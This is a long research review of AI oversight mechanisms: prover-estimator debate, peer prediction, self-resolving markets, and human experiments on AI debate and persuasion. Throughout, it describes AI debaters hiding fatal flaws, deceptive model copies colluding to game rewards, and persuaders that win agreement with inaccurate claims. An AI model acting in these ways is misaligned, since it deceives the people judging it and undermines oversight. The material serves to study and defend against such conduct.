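Refuting a false claim may be practically impossible even when both sides know it is false. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, reports that in tests with people, dishonest debaters could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. Barnes and Christiano had no remedy for these *obfuscated arguments*.

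The problem arises in recursive debate, where the opponent keeps picking a subclaim to dispute until they reach one the judge can settle. Shah's example of the long sum uses this method. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a reviewer who disputes what one function in a program returns, then a single step inside that function, and finally the version of a software library, which the judge can look up. The reviewer can win this way only if they know roughly where the bug is.

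Suppose a debater claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test proves that the number has factors without revealing them. The dishonest debater divides the candidates for the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. One of these ten claims is false, but neither debater knows which, because no published method finds such factors quickly on an ordinary computer. The honest debater has to guess a range, then one of ten smaller ranges within it, and so on. After ten rounds, its chosen range will contain the factor in one debate out of ten billion.

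Brown-Cohen and colleagues make the opponent's job easier in *prover-estimator debate*. The prover splits the claim into subclaims, and the opponent, called the estimator, only has to give a probability for each. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. When the prover splits that subclaim further, the estimator's probabilities for the new parts imply a new probability for the subclaim. The prover gains the difference between the old and new probabilities if it was right about the direction, and loses it otherwise. The estimator gets the opposite. In the last round, human judgment replaces the new estimates.

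The estimator can give each of the ten ranges a 10% chance of containing the factor. If the prover splits one range into ten parts, each part has a 1% chance. Suppose the prover chooses one part and claims that 1% is too high, and the judge can now check that part. The prover will be right 99 times in 100, earning 0.01 each time, and wrong once, losing 0.99. It therefore gains nothing on average by hiding the flaw, and the estimator doesn't need to find it.

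The estimator, however, can cast a little doubt on everything an honest prover says. The guarantee that the prover can still win depends on the *stability* of its argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies of a drug find that it works, when two-thirds of them do. Overturning the majority takes errors in a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. For a proof with 100 essential steps, ρ is 100, and a 1% doubt about each step can remove all confidence in the conclusion.

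An honest prover that has a stable argument and can answer its subclaims can expect a reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ over d rounds of splitting. If a prover is right on only a fraction of the questions, the estimator can limit it to about that fraction of this reward. Stability also reduces the number of debates needed for training. With ten subclaims per round, five rounds and ρ = 4, a useful training signal takes on the order of a thousand debates, compared with 100,000 if the opponent picks subclaims at random.

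The estimator can defeat an unstable argument whether or not it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety. Some true claims will lose, much like the one that cost 100 to defend, but a false claim can't win just because its flaw is hard to find. The prover also needs only one stable argument for its answer, so it has a reason to look for one.

The proof is less reassuring about training. It shows that a good enough estimator exists, but the procedure for constructing one needs the true answers at every step, so nobody can run it. The bound on the estimator's size also includes a factor of 2³ᑫ for q subclaims per round, which is about a billion for q = 10. A July 2026 revision replaced the theorem's definition of stability after three researchers, who then joined as authors, found an error in the original.

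### Predicting another informant's answer

Prover-estimator debate still ends with a person checking something. In *peer prediction*, nobody has to. An informant earns more when its answer helps someone predict what another informant said. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply the idea to language models. One model is the source, another is the target, and a third, the *expert*, predicts the target's answer before and after reading the source's. The source receives

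log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

This is an information-gain reward that uses the target's answer in place of the truth. Suppose the expert gives a 40% chance that the target will call a program broken. The source then describes an input that makes the program fail, and the expert moves to 80%. The source earns 1 bit if the target calls the program broken and loses 1.58 bits if the target says it works.

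Each model takes a turn as source and as target without being told which role it has. If all of them, including the expert, share the same prior, honest answers from everyone form an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher reward. Qiu and colleagues also prove an approximate version for models with different priors, provided there are many participants and experts, all from the same population. In both theorems, an honest answer reports the model's private belief, which may be mistaken.

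For the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions from 85 subjects and used the answer key only to measure accuracy. They first made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. Then they trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers, each pairing an answer that had a high peer-prediction score with one that had a low score. The expert was a model with 135 million parameters. This training recovered most of the lost accuracy and did better than training on direct ratings from either the expert or a 7-billion-parameter model.

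Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the scores could distinguish honest models from copies they had instructed to deceive. Direct ratings did worse than chance when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the size of the judge. Peer prediction improved as the size gap widened, and still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. They suggest that a capable expert can work out much of the answer alone, while a weak one has to rely on the source, so a misleading source harms the weak expert's predictions more and receives a lower score. The trend was far from uniform. A 360-million-parameter expert scored the honest copy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model higher than the deceptive copy on 80% of questions, but a 3-billion-parameter expert did so for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on only 44%.

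Honesty and correctness can also come apart. Qiu and colleagues measured how closely each kind of score tracked whether an answer was right, where 1 would be a perfect correlation:

| Parameters in the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct rating |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
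| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

All of these correlations are low, partly because an answer is either right or wrong while the scores vary continuously. The negative ones may partly reflect the mix of questions, since a strong expert learns most from other answers on hard questions, which participants also tend to get wrong. Still, a developer who replaced a small expert with a better model could end up with a worse reward. Qiu and colleagues suggest choosing the expert by trying several on tasks with known answers, so the method still needs some ground truth.

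The correlation between average scores and average accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The open questions for which a developer would most want this reward probably resemble the humanities questions more.

### A market that settles itself

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, arrange the informants in a queue. Each sees all the earlier reports, combines them with some private information, and states a probability. After every report, the market closes with a small fixed probability. If the last report is f, someone who moved the market from q to r receives

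f log(r/q) + (1 − f) log((1 − r)/(1 − q))

This is Hanson's market payment, averaged over the two possible answers as if the last informant's report, f, were the true probability. That report is used in place of the truth because the last informant has seen everyone else's reports. The last few informants receive a flat fee because they are too close to the end to be paid this way.

The distance is necessary because an informant can otherwise gain by misleading the person whose report determines the reward. In Srinivasan and colleagues' example, the market starts at 50%. The first informant has private information that should move it to either 99% or 49%, and the second knows almost nothing. Suppose the information supports 49%. If the first informant reports that, the second will stay close to 49%, and the first will earn practically nothing. If the first reports 99%, the second will believe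 it and report about 99%, and the first will earn 0.64 nats. Hiding the first report from the second informant doesn't help, because the first would then shade it towards what the second probably already believes.

Srinivasan and colleagues solve this by placing enough independent informants in between to make the effect of a lie negligible. With enough later informants, honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium. The number needed depends heavily on how much each informant knows. Suppose each informant runs an independent test of a program, and each test is right 80% of the time. By the formula in the paper, 21 later testers are enough to guarantee that no one can expect to shift the final report by more than one percentage point by lying. If each test is right only 60% of the time, the number rises to 149.

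Honest reporting isn't the only equilibrium. Everyone could repeat the same number regardless of what they know, but then nobody after the first informant earns anything, so honesty is more attractive. Everyone could also swap "yes" and "no", which pays as well as honesty, though it is hard to see how they would settle on it. Scoring each report against the one a fixed number of places later is more dangerous. If that number is even, informants can alternate between 0% and 100% and collect unlimited payments. Scoring everyone against the same final report prevents this.

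Srinivasan and colleagues offer proofs but no experiments, and describe earlier tests of peer prediction as few, with mixed results. A review, *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), discusses a market on whether scientific findings would replicate. The replications took so long that the organizers paid traders according to the final prices, which predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly. But the traders had expected the replications to settle their bets, so the result can't show how people behave when they know only a later price will count.

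### Collusion and shared errors

The equilibrium results for the marginal-value mechanism, peer prediction and the self-resolving market show only that no single participant gains by deviating alone. They don't rule out gains from collusion. In the marginal-value mechanism, the judge's intermediate actions cancel when the copies' rewards are summed, leaving the judge's final estimate of the total improvement. Two copies that disclose only the persuasive claim receive 0.31 nats between them, while two that also disclose the correction receive 0.04. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh accept that any fixed number of copies might collude, so they leave the number open, which means another copy can always join and earn a reward by correcting the record. That helps only if the new copy isn't colluding too, and a copy of the same model may well reason its way into doing so.

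The self-resolving market has a similar weakness. If the market starts at 50% and everyone agrees to report near-certainty from the start, the group collects almost 0.69 nats in total, whatever the truth. Random closing makes such collusion harder because nobody knows who will report last. Srinivasan and colleagues also suggest putting trusted informants at the end, if the organizer has enough of them. Prover-estimator debate is zero-sum, so the two sides can't raise their combined reward by colluding.

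Qiu and colleagues tested peer prediction with four copies of a Llama model, of which one, two or three had instructions to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the honest copies scored higher when there was one deceiver, but the deceivers scored higher when there were two. With a 360-million-parameter expert, the honest copies still scored higher against two deceivers, and results were mixed with three. To check whether the method simply rewards answers that resemble the majority's, they mixed models from three families, with as many deceptive models as honest ones, and again found that weaker experts detected deception better. The pattern also held for a model that had learned, through ordinary training on human feedback, to mislead people.

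None of these deception tests covers an honest mistake that the models share. If several models learned the same misconception from the same data, repeating it helps an expert predict the others' answers just as well as the truth would. Like debate between two copies of one model, the marginal-value mechanism misses such mistakes because all its advisors have the same knowledge by design. Prover-estimator debate at least ends with human judgment, but people also make systematic errors, a problem Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave to future work.

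The self-resolving market depends on a stated assumption that, once the true answer is fixed, knowing one informant's information doesn't help you predict another's. Shared errors violate this assumption. Suppose five testers report in turn that a program works, each relying on a test that is right 80% of the time. If the tests are independent, the market's probability that the program works should rise from 50% to 99.9%. If all five unknowingly ran the same test, the probability will still rise to 99.9%, although the evidence justifies only 80%. The first tester then earns 0.47 nats when scored against the fifth tester's report, compared with an expected 0.19 when scored against a check of the program.

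## Experiments with human judges of AI debate and consultancy

Whether any of these rewards would work in practice depends on how real judges respond to advice. Since 2023, several research groups have tested judges' responses on questions whose answers the researchers knew, so they could measure what the judges learned. Their data also allow rough estimates of what advisors would have received under different rewards.

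### Debates about a hidden story

Michael and colleagues collected 413 debates and consultancies at New York University in 2023. The 19 participants, twelve of them from the university's debating team, served as both judges and advisors. Each question was about a science-fiction story that the advisors had read. The judge saw only their arguments and the short passages they quoted. The software highlighted genuine quotations, so an advisor could quote selectively but couldn't pass off invented text as the story's. Judges could ask questions and decided when to end the session. In some sessions, OpenAI's GPT-4 played the advisors.

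Each judge received a score of

log₂ p* − 0.05t

where p* is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. The length penalty doesn't depend on the stated probability, so it cancels out in any comparison between an honest report and a dishonest one, and the rule stays strictly proper. It does affect when the judge should stop. A judge who updates correctly expects the log score to rise by as much as entropy falls, so another round is worth its cost only if the judge expects it to remove more than 0.05 bits of uncertainty. Judges earned an hourly wage whatever their score, which counted only towards their place on a leaderboard.

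Each debater's score was log₂ of the probability the judge finally gave to their side. This is a form of agreement reward, but it isn't zero-sum. A judge at 50% gives each debater −1, for a total of −2. A judge at 90% gives one debater −0.15 and the other −3.32, for a total of −3.47. Two debaters who pooled their scores would therefore do best by leaving the judge undecided. The leaderboards gave the students no reason to do this, but a developer who used this formula to train one model to play both sides might end up with an uninformative debater.

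| Advisors | Sessions | Judge was right | Average judge score | Bits learned per round | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two humans, debating | 154 | 84% | −0.89 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| One human consultant | 96 | 74% | −1.24 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Two GPT-4 debaters | 87 | 78% | −1.20 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| One GPT-4 consultant | 76 | 80% | −1.16 | 0.01 | 0.17 |

Calibration error is the typical gap between how confident judges were and how often they were right.

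Only judges of debates between humans scored better than −1, the score a judge would get by saying 50% at the start and stopping there. Judges of human consultancies scored −1.24 even though they were right 74% of the time. The length penalty accounts for at most 0.2 of that, and confident mistakes explain much of the rest. For example, a judge who is right 74% of the time scores −0.83 by always claiming 74% confidence, but −1.18 by always claiming 95%. A reward for reducing uncertainty would instead rank 95% confidence above 74%. If the judge began at 50%, the advisor would earn 0.17 bits for leaving the judge at 74% and 0.71 bits for 95%.

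Human consultants quoted more of the story per round than human debaters did, yet the judge learned far less from each round. In 52% of the wrong verdicts after consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the wrong verdicts after debates, the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence. In a third of them, the judge stopped after a single round or immediately after changing sides, so neither debater could respond to the judge's final reasoning.

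The ten-point advantage of human debate is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). Michael and colleagues also introduced consultancy partway through the project, when the group of participants had changed somewhat. Debate had no advantage when GPT-4 was the advisor.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Nearly all of those judges began close to 50%, because they knew nothing about the stories. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) instead recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 skeptics. The judges assessed claims that experts had checked against journal articles, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o argued for three rounds, with access to relevant sources that the judges didn't have. Before and after the three rounds, the judges marked the claim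 true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies. Accuracy hardly changed when the consultant argued for the judge's first answer (60.0% to 61.3%). When the consultant argued against it, accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7% overall and from 65.5% to 52.6% among mainstream judges. The worst cases were the 140 sessions in which a consultant with the wrong answer faced a judge who had started with the right one. Only 49% of those judges were still right at the end.

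Given these results, a reward for the judge's final agreement would have favored consultants who defended the correct answer, because judges ended up agreeing with 84% of them and 63% of those who defended the wrong one. But the judges already leaned that way before hearing any advice, agreeing with 62% of the correct consultants and 39% of the incorrect ones. Consultants raised agreement by a little over 20 points whether they were right or wrong, so a reward for only that increase would have been about the same for defending either answer.

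A reward for changing the judge's mind would have favoured consultancy over debate. Judges changed their verdict in 35% to 38% of consultancies and 24% to 28% of debates, depending on their prior views. Many of the extra changes were from a right verdict to a wrong one. Among mainstream judges, this happened in 22.9% of consultancies and 8.6% of debates. Debate was not clearly better at correcting wrong verdicts.

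In the debates, the skeptics and the mainstream judges began with almost the same accuracy (62% and 64%), so their general views of the pandemic may have had little bearing on many of the claims. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tied their questions more closely to what people already believed. They first asked participants about a general belief, such as whether anyone has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They then asked a more specific question, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or merely funded research and lost interest. Participants' specific answers fitted their general beliefs in 67% of cases.

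Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in the debates and served as the consultant. It had no hidden text to draw on, so its main advantage over the judges was greater knowledge. Carro and colleagues analysed 507 human judgments from five experiments, in which each judge heard about one question. They paid participants mainly for their time and mention no scoring rule for the confidence ratings.

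Among 92 judges, debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. The judges who started with the wrong general belief improved most, from 20% to 44%. Among 80 other judges, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy, a change well within chance. Debate and consultancy each corrected about a fifth of their judges, but they again differed in harm, with consultancy turning 22.5% of judges from right to wrong and debate 4.3%. Most of the language models that Carro and colleagues tried as judges gained little or nothing from debate.

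The 16-point gain probably overstates the benefit. The debate group happened to start ten points below the consultancy group, and with so few judges, the nine-point gap in their final accuracy could easily be due to chance. Two other groups read debates before discussing them, and their accuracy rose by 11 and 4 points. Across all 324 judges, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, so ten points is a better estimate.

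Another 89 judges read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. This is a stricter test of learning, because the judge can't just repeat the conclusion of the more convincing debater. Accuracy was 50.6% on the question before the debate and 58.4% on the related question after it, but the second figure wasn't reliably better than guessing. The debaters were told to defend the general belief behind their answer, which should have made it easier for judges to apply what they read to a related question.

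### More certain but no better informed

The confidence ratings in Carro and colleagues' study make it possible to compare two of the rewards directly.

| | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 51.3% to 48.8% | 41.3% to 57.6% |
| Average confidence | 57.4 to 73.4 | 58.2 to 67.9 |
| Estimated fall in entropy | 0.15 bits | 0.08 bits |
| Estimated gain in log score on the truth | −0.19 bits | +0.04 bits |

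The estimates in the last two rows assume that every judge in a group had the group's average confidence and meant it as the probability of being right. Neither assumption is quite true, so only the direction of the results deserves much weight. An uncertainty-reduction reward would have given the consultant about twice as much as the two debaters combined. An information-gain reward would have penalized the consultant and given the debaters a small positive reward.

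Rahman and colleagues found a similar pattern. They report the Brier score as a positive error, so lower is better, and a judge who always says 50% gets 0.25. Their judges averaged 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, so the judges in consultancies would have scored better by always saying 50%. When mainstream judges began and ended with the wrong answer, their confidence in it rose by 20 points after a consultancy and by 10 after a debate.

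Judges can also become more certain with no advisor present. Carro and colleagues put 127 judges into small online groups to discuss the debate they had read. Accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while average confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1. A developer who measured the judges' uncertainty after such a discussion would reward the advisor for confidence the judges had gained from one another.

Judges' confidence still somewhat predicted whether they were right. In a pool of judges who had read debates, 61% were right overall, compared with 75% of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more. After collecting the data, Carro and colleagues sorted 216 judges who had read debates into 72 groups of three and took a vote in each. Simple majority voting raised group accuracy from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by confidence raised it from 45.8% to 65.3%. The weighted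 vote had the best final accuracy in the study, but debate improved accuracy by about 19 points under both methods, and the final difference between them was only two groups out of 72.

Weighting judges by their confidence is also safer than rewarding advisors for raising that confidence. The confidence ratings were informative in a setting where no advisor had learned to inflate them, and an advisor rewarded for reducing uncertainty would have a strong incentive to inflate them.

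### Swaying judges with style

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that varied the style of argument while keeping the evidence almost the same. It used 68 written debates about four detective stories. One AI debater accused the culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect whom many earlier readers had believed guilty. Both debaters had the whole story, but the judge read only their six speeches.

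In 64 of the debates, Liu and colleagues altered one side's later speeches so that the debater kept returning to its opening facts, relied on a logical fallacy, used impressive jargon, or argued at greater length. Half of the alterations helped the side that was right. Each of 369 participants judged one debate and earned an extra $0.50 for correctly naming the culprit, but this bonus gave them no reason to report their confidence honestly.

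Judges sided with the altered debater 59% of the time. Liu and colleagues estimate that the alterations shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). None of the four techniques had a significant effect by itself. The researchers had kept an altered version of a debate only if it swayed at least one of six language models towards the altered side and none away from it. The result therefore applies to rhetoric selected for its effect, and training on an agreement reward would select for roughly the same thing.

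In the unaltered debates, 71% of judges chose the first speaker. When Liu and colleagues altered the first speaker's arguments, 67% chose that speaker, so the alteration gave no visible help. When they altered the second speaker's arguments, only 50% chose the first speaker. The whole shift seems to come from altering the second speaker's arguments, although only 72 people judged the unaltered debates.

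Those 72 people named the right culprit only about half the time, so debate did poorly here even without any tricks. Nobody recorded what they believed beforehand, so we can't tell how much they learned. Across all the debates, judges were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to speaking order, but they fixed the order within each story, and the judges who explained their verdicts were right 29% to 72% of the time, depending on the story. With only four stories, the culprit's accuser could simply have spoken first in the easier ones.

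Of the 196 judges who explained in writing their verdict on an altered debate, 62% had sided with the altered debater. Only two of the eight who pointed to an inconsistency had done the same. Looking for inconsistencies may help judges resist the altered debater, but eight people are far too few to tell, and all of them were reading the easiest story. Judges who relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, while the others were right 46% of the time. In a story about a stolen necklace, for example, the deciding clue was a set of heel marks in the carpet, but many judges focused on a colonel's large pockets. Relying on physical evidence didn't protect judges from the rhetoric, since 69% of those who did so still chose the altered side.

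The 88 judges who correctly identified the altered side were less likely than the others to choose it (48% against 63%), but they were no better at naming the culprit. They distrusted the rhetorical style, which in this experiment was as common on the correct side as on the wrong one.

Judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. More confident judges were also slightly more likely to side with the altered debater. A reward for certainty would therefore have slightly favoured the rhetoric without favouring the truth.

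### When judges check the answer themselves

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose which answer each advisor defended. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, instead studied open consultancy, in which GPT-4 gave its own answer and was right 75% of the time. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. The freelancers knew the AI was usually but not always right. They gave a probability before seeing its answer, another after reading it, and a third after about 20 minutes of online research. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.

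The judges' final verdicts were right 74% of the time without the list and 73% with it, and they would have done as well by adopting GPT-4's answer every time. Experts who examined the lists for the questions GPT-4 got wrong thought only 39% of the suggestions would help a non-expert find the right answer.

The freelancers became better informed on average. Without the list, their average log-odds on the correct answer rose from 0.14 to 1.31, equivalent to a rise from 53% to 79%. An information-gain reward would have credited GPT-4 with part of this gain. But when GPT-4's answer was wrong, the freelancers still moved towards it after reading it and moved further after their own research, though less far than when it was right. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI and had taken this as confirmation.

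This bears on proposals to score advice against the judge's later belief instead of the truth. Twenty minutes of research made judges more accurate on average, so the later belief is the better standard overall. But for GPT-4's wrong answers, which matter most, waiting until after the research to score them would have increased its reward. A developer would probably do better to get the later report from someone who hadn't seen the advisor's answer.

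In a smaller experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people chat with an older model, GPT-3.5, before answering. Half of them also read a short AI-written argument for each answer. Those who only chatted were right 69% of the time, those who also read the arguments 73%, and the model alone 75%. Reading the arguments therefore raised judges' accuracy to roughly what it would have been if they had simply accepted the model's answers.

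Deference can look like successful oversight. In a 2022 experiment, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a language model outperformed both people alone and the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found that, on exam-style questions, people did best when they didn't talk to the model, and longer conversations were associated with more wrong answers. They suggest that many participants answered when they knew the answer and otherwise trusted the model. This strategy beats either partner alone, even though nobody checks the model's answers. The evidence for this reading is indirect, because harder questions may also have led to longer conversations. The pattern also didn't appear on questions about long stories.

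### Advisors with nothing to gain

None of these advisors was rewarded for what the judge believed, except the students in New York, who competed for places on a leaderboard. The researchers gave general-purpose models a question or a side and asked them to argue. The estimates above therefore rank only what these advisors did, and an advisor trained for thousands of rounds on one of these rewards might behave very differently.

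The judges also had little chance to adapt. Most dealt with a given kind of advisor only once or a handful of times, often for a few minutes, whereas the theory of persuasion assumes a judge who knows how the advisor selects evidence. With repeated contact, judges might learn to discount what a consultant says, or they might learn to trust a model that is usually right. Someone already knew the answer to every question in these experiments, but rewards for reducing uncertainty would matter most on questions that nobody can yet answer.

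The New York experiment suggests how much the advisor's skill matters. Human consultants who defended a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4. Judges were right more often when GPT-4 defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%), perhaps because its lies were easy to spot. An experimenter who had tested only GPT-4 might have concluded that advisors earn more from an agreement reward by being honest. Replacing GPT-4 with skilled humans lowered judges' accuracy after consultancies from 80% to 74% and raised it after debates from 78% to 84%. Michael and colleagues see this as a sign that debate works better with more skilled advisors and consultancy works worse, though neither difference is large for groups of this size. They also suspect that GPT-4 was a poor liar partly because its developers had trained it to be helpful and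 honest, and further training on an agreement reward could undo that.

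## Experiments with people advised by a single AI

Most people who ask an AI for advice don't hear anyone argue against it. Some large recent experiments measured how much a single AI can change people's opinions, and one came close to training the AI on an agreement reward. Other experiments measured how much of an AI's information people use in their decisions.

### Winning agreement on political questions

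*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models for about nine minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The model tried to persuade them of a stance the researchers had chosen. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final opinion between these participants and a control group.

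To make the models more persuasive, the researchers trained another model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much each reply would shift the listener's opinion. At every turn, the persuader drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. In effect, this method chooses replies by an agreement reward minus the listener's initial agreement. It does not change the persuader's weights, so full training would probably have a larger effect. The method still made open-weight Llama models 2.3 points more persuasive on average. The smallest Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, improved from about 6 points to 9, which matched a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points.

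The replies chosen for the Llama models contained more factual claims, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points. Accuracy fell much more with instructions to rely on facts and evidence, the most persuasive of eight strategies. With these instructions, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made over 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the accurate share fell from 78% to 62%.

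Falsehood itself doesn't seem to persuade people. When the researchers told a Llama model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Each extra claim, however, was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. A model that has to make 25 claims in nine minutes presumably runs out of well-supported ones.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would shift opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition. From their figures, a listener would hear about three times as many accurate claims (15.5 instead of 4.7) and seven times as many inaccurate ones (6.6 instead of 0.9). Nobody tested what the listeners had learned, and most political positions can't be checked against a known correct answer, so it isn't clear whether they ended up better informed.

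Listeners probably couldn't tell when a persuader's claims were inaccurate. A follow-up study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI persuaders beat every group of humans, including elite debaters who had researched the issues and competed for cash prizes. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. A developer who rewarded an AI based on how much listeners said they had learned would therefore reward inaccurate claims as well as accurate ones.

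Restricting the AI to human message lengths and typing speeds cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it was then only as persuasive as debaters who had practised against it. Among people who answered a second survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A reward based on a much later report would therefore be far smaller for this kind of persuasion, although people may forget sound information just as quickly.

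### The price of a false claim

Agreement and belief-movement rewards both encourage an advisor to make many claims, with no penalty for the false ones. An advisor that receives one unit of reward for each point of opinion shift would gain 6.5 units by moving from the average condition to the most persuasive one, while making about 5.7 more false claims. A penalty of roughly 1.15 units per false claim would cancel the gain. This figure is rough because the two conditions differ in several ways. Such a penalty is practical even for some questions that nobody can settle, because a fact-checker can often test individual claims when the overall answer is unknown.

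Instructing an advisor to be accurate can also help. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that language models can talk people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them. Telling the model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting the theories. Still, neither a fine nor an instruction of this kind would stop an advisor from showing only the genuine tests that a broken program passes.

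### Quiz questions with a right answer

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) used questions with two possible answers so they could measure how persuasion affected accuracy. Of 888 quiz takers, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with another person and 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The questions covered trivia, illusions and forecasts. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Human persuaders could earn bonuses for winning people over, while Claude was given only instructions. Quiz takers could earn bonuses for correct answers.

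Quiz takers gave the answer their persuader was steering them toward 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9% when it was a human. A second experiment used DeepSeek v3 and a partly different set of questions.

| Persuader | Change in accuracy when arguing for the right answer | Change when arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paid human | +7.8 points | −7.8 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +12.2 points | −15.1 points |
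| DeepSeek v3 | +8.3 points | −17.5 points |

The changes are relative to people who took the same quiz alone. On average across the two kinds of question, the more persuasive advisors made people slightly less accurate.

As in the COVID-19 consultancies, rewarding agreement would have favoured honesty only because people leaned towards the right answer anyway. Rewarding the size of the change would have given Claude a little more for deceiving people, because people working alone were right 70% of the time and so their accuracy could fall further than it could rise.

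Claude's advantage over human persuaders started at about 13 points and shrank by about one point per question, mostly because quiz takers increasingly resisted its wrong answers. After quiz takers had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it, they complied with Claude 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. No such difference appeared with human persuaders. This is a modest version of the discounting that persuasion theory assumes, and it depended on Claude contradicting something the quiz taker already knew. A judge could rarely catch an advisor this way on a question beyond the judge's knowledge.

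### Information people leave unused

An advisor can also offer good information that has little effect. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, measure how much a signal could add to what someone's decisions already contain. Let D be the person's existing decisions, V the new signal, and R the average payoff from making the best possible use of whatever is in the brackets. The *agent-complementary information value* of the signal is

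R(D, V) − R(D)

Suppose that it rains on 30 days in 100 and that, as in one of their examples, a person loses 100 by getting caught without an umbrella and 50 by carrying one on a dry day. Someone who never carries an umbrella loses 30 a day on average. Someone who carries one on 40 days, 20 of them wet, and gets caught on the other 10 wet days loses 20 a day. An AI forecast is right on 80% of wet days and 80% of dry days, and its mistakes are unrelated to the person's. Anyone who knew all this would do best by following the forecast, which would reduce the loss to 13 a day, so the forecast's complementary value is 20 − 13 = 7. If the person sees the forecast but reduces their loss only to 18 a day, they have used 2 of the 7.

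A different AI might predict rain on exactly the 40 days when the person already carries an umbrella. It would be worth nothing to this person, although it would be worth 10 a day to someone with no other information.

Guo and colleagues had 421 people estimate the prices of 12 houses and then revise their estimates after seeing an AI's. Everyone saw six facts about each house, but the researchers had disguised two of them so that people couldn't interpret them. One AI used all six facts and another used only the four that people could understand. The researchers added noise to the six-fact AI to make the two about equally accurate. The six-fact AI had more than twice the complementary value of the other, equivalent to cutting percentage error by 4.6 points rather than 2.0.

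People's average error fell by 6.2 points with the first AI and 6.0 with the second. (Both falls exceed the complementary values because a perfect reasoner could have corrected some errors in the first guesses without any AI.) The two falls differed by much less than the complementary values did. When the display highlighted the facts from which the AI had drawn information that people lacked, errors fell by 6.9 points with the first AI and 5.3 with the second. A more ordinary explanation of the first AI's estimate reduced errors no more than giving no explanation.

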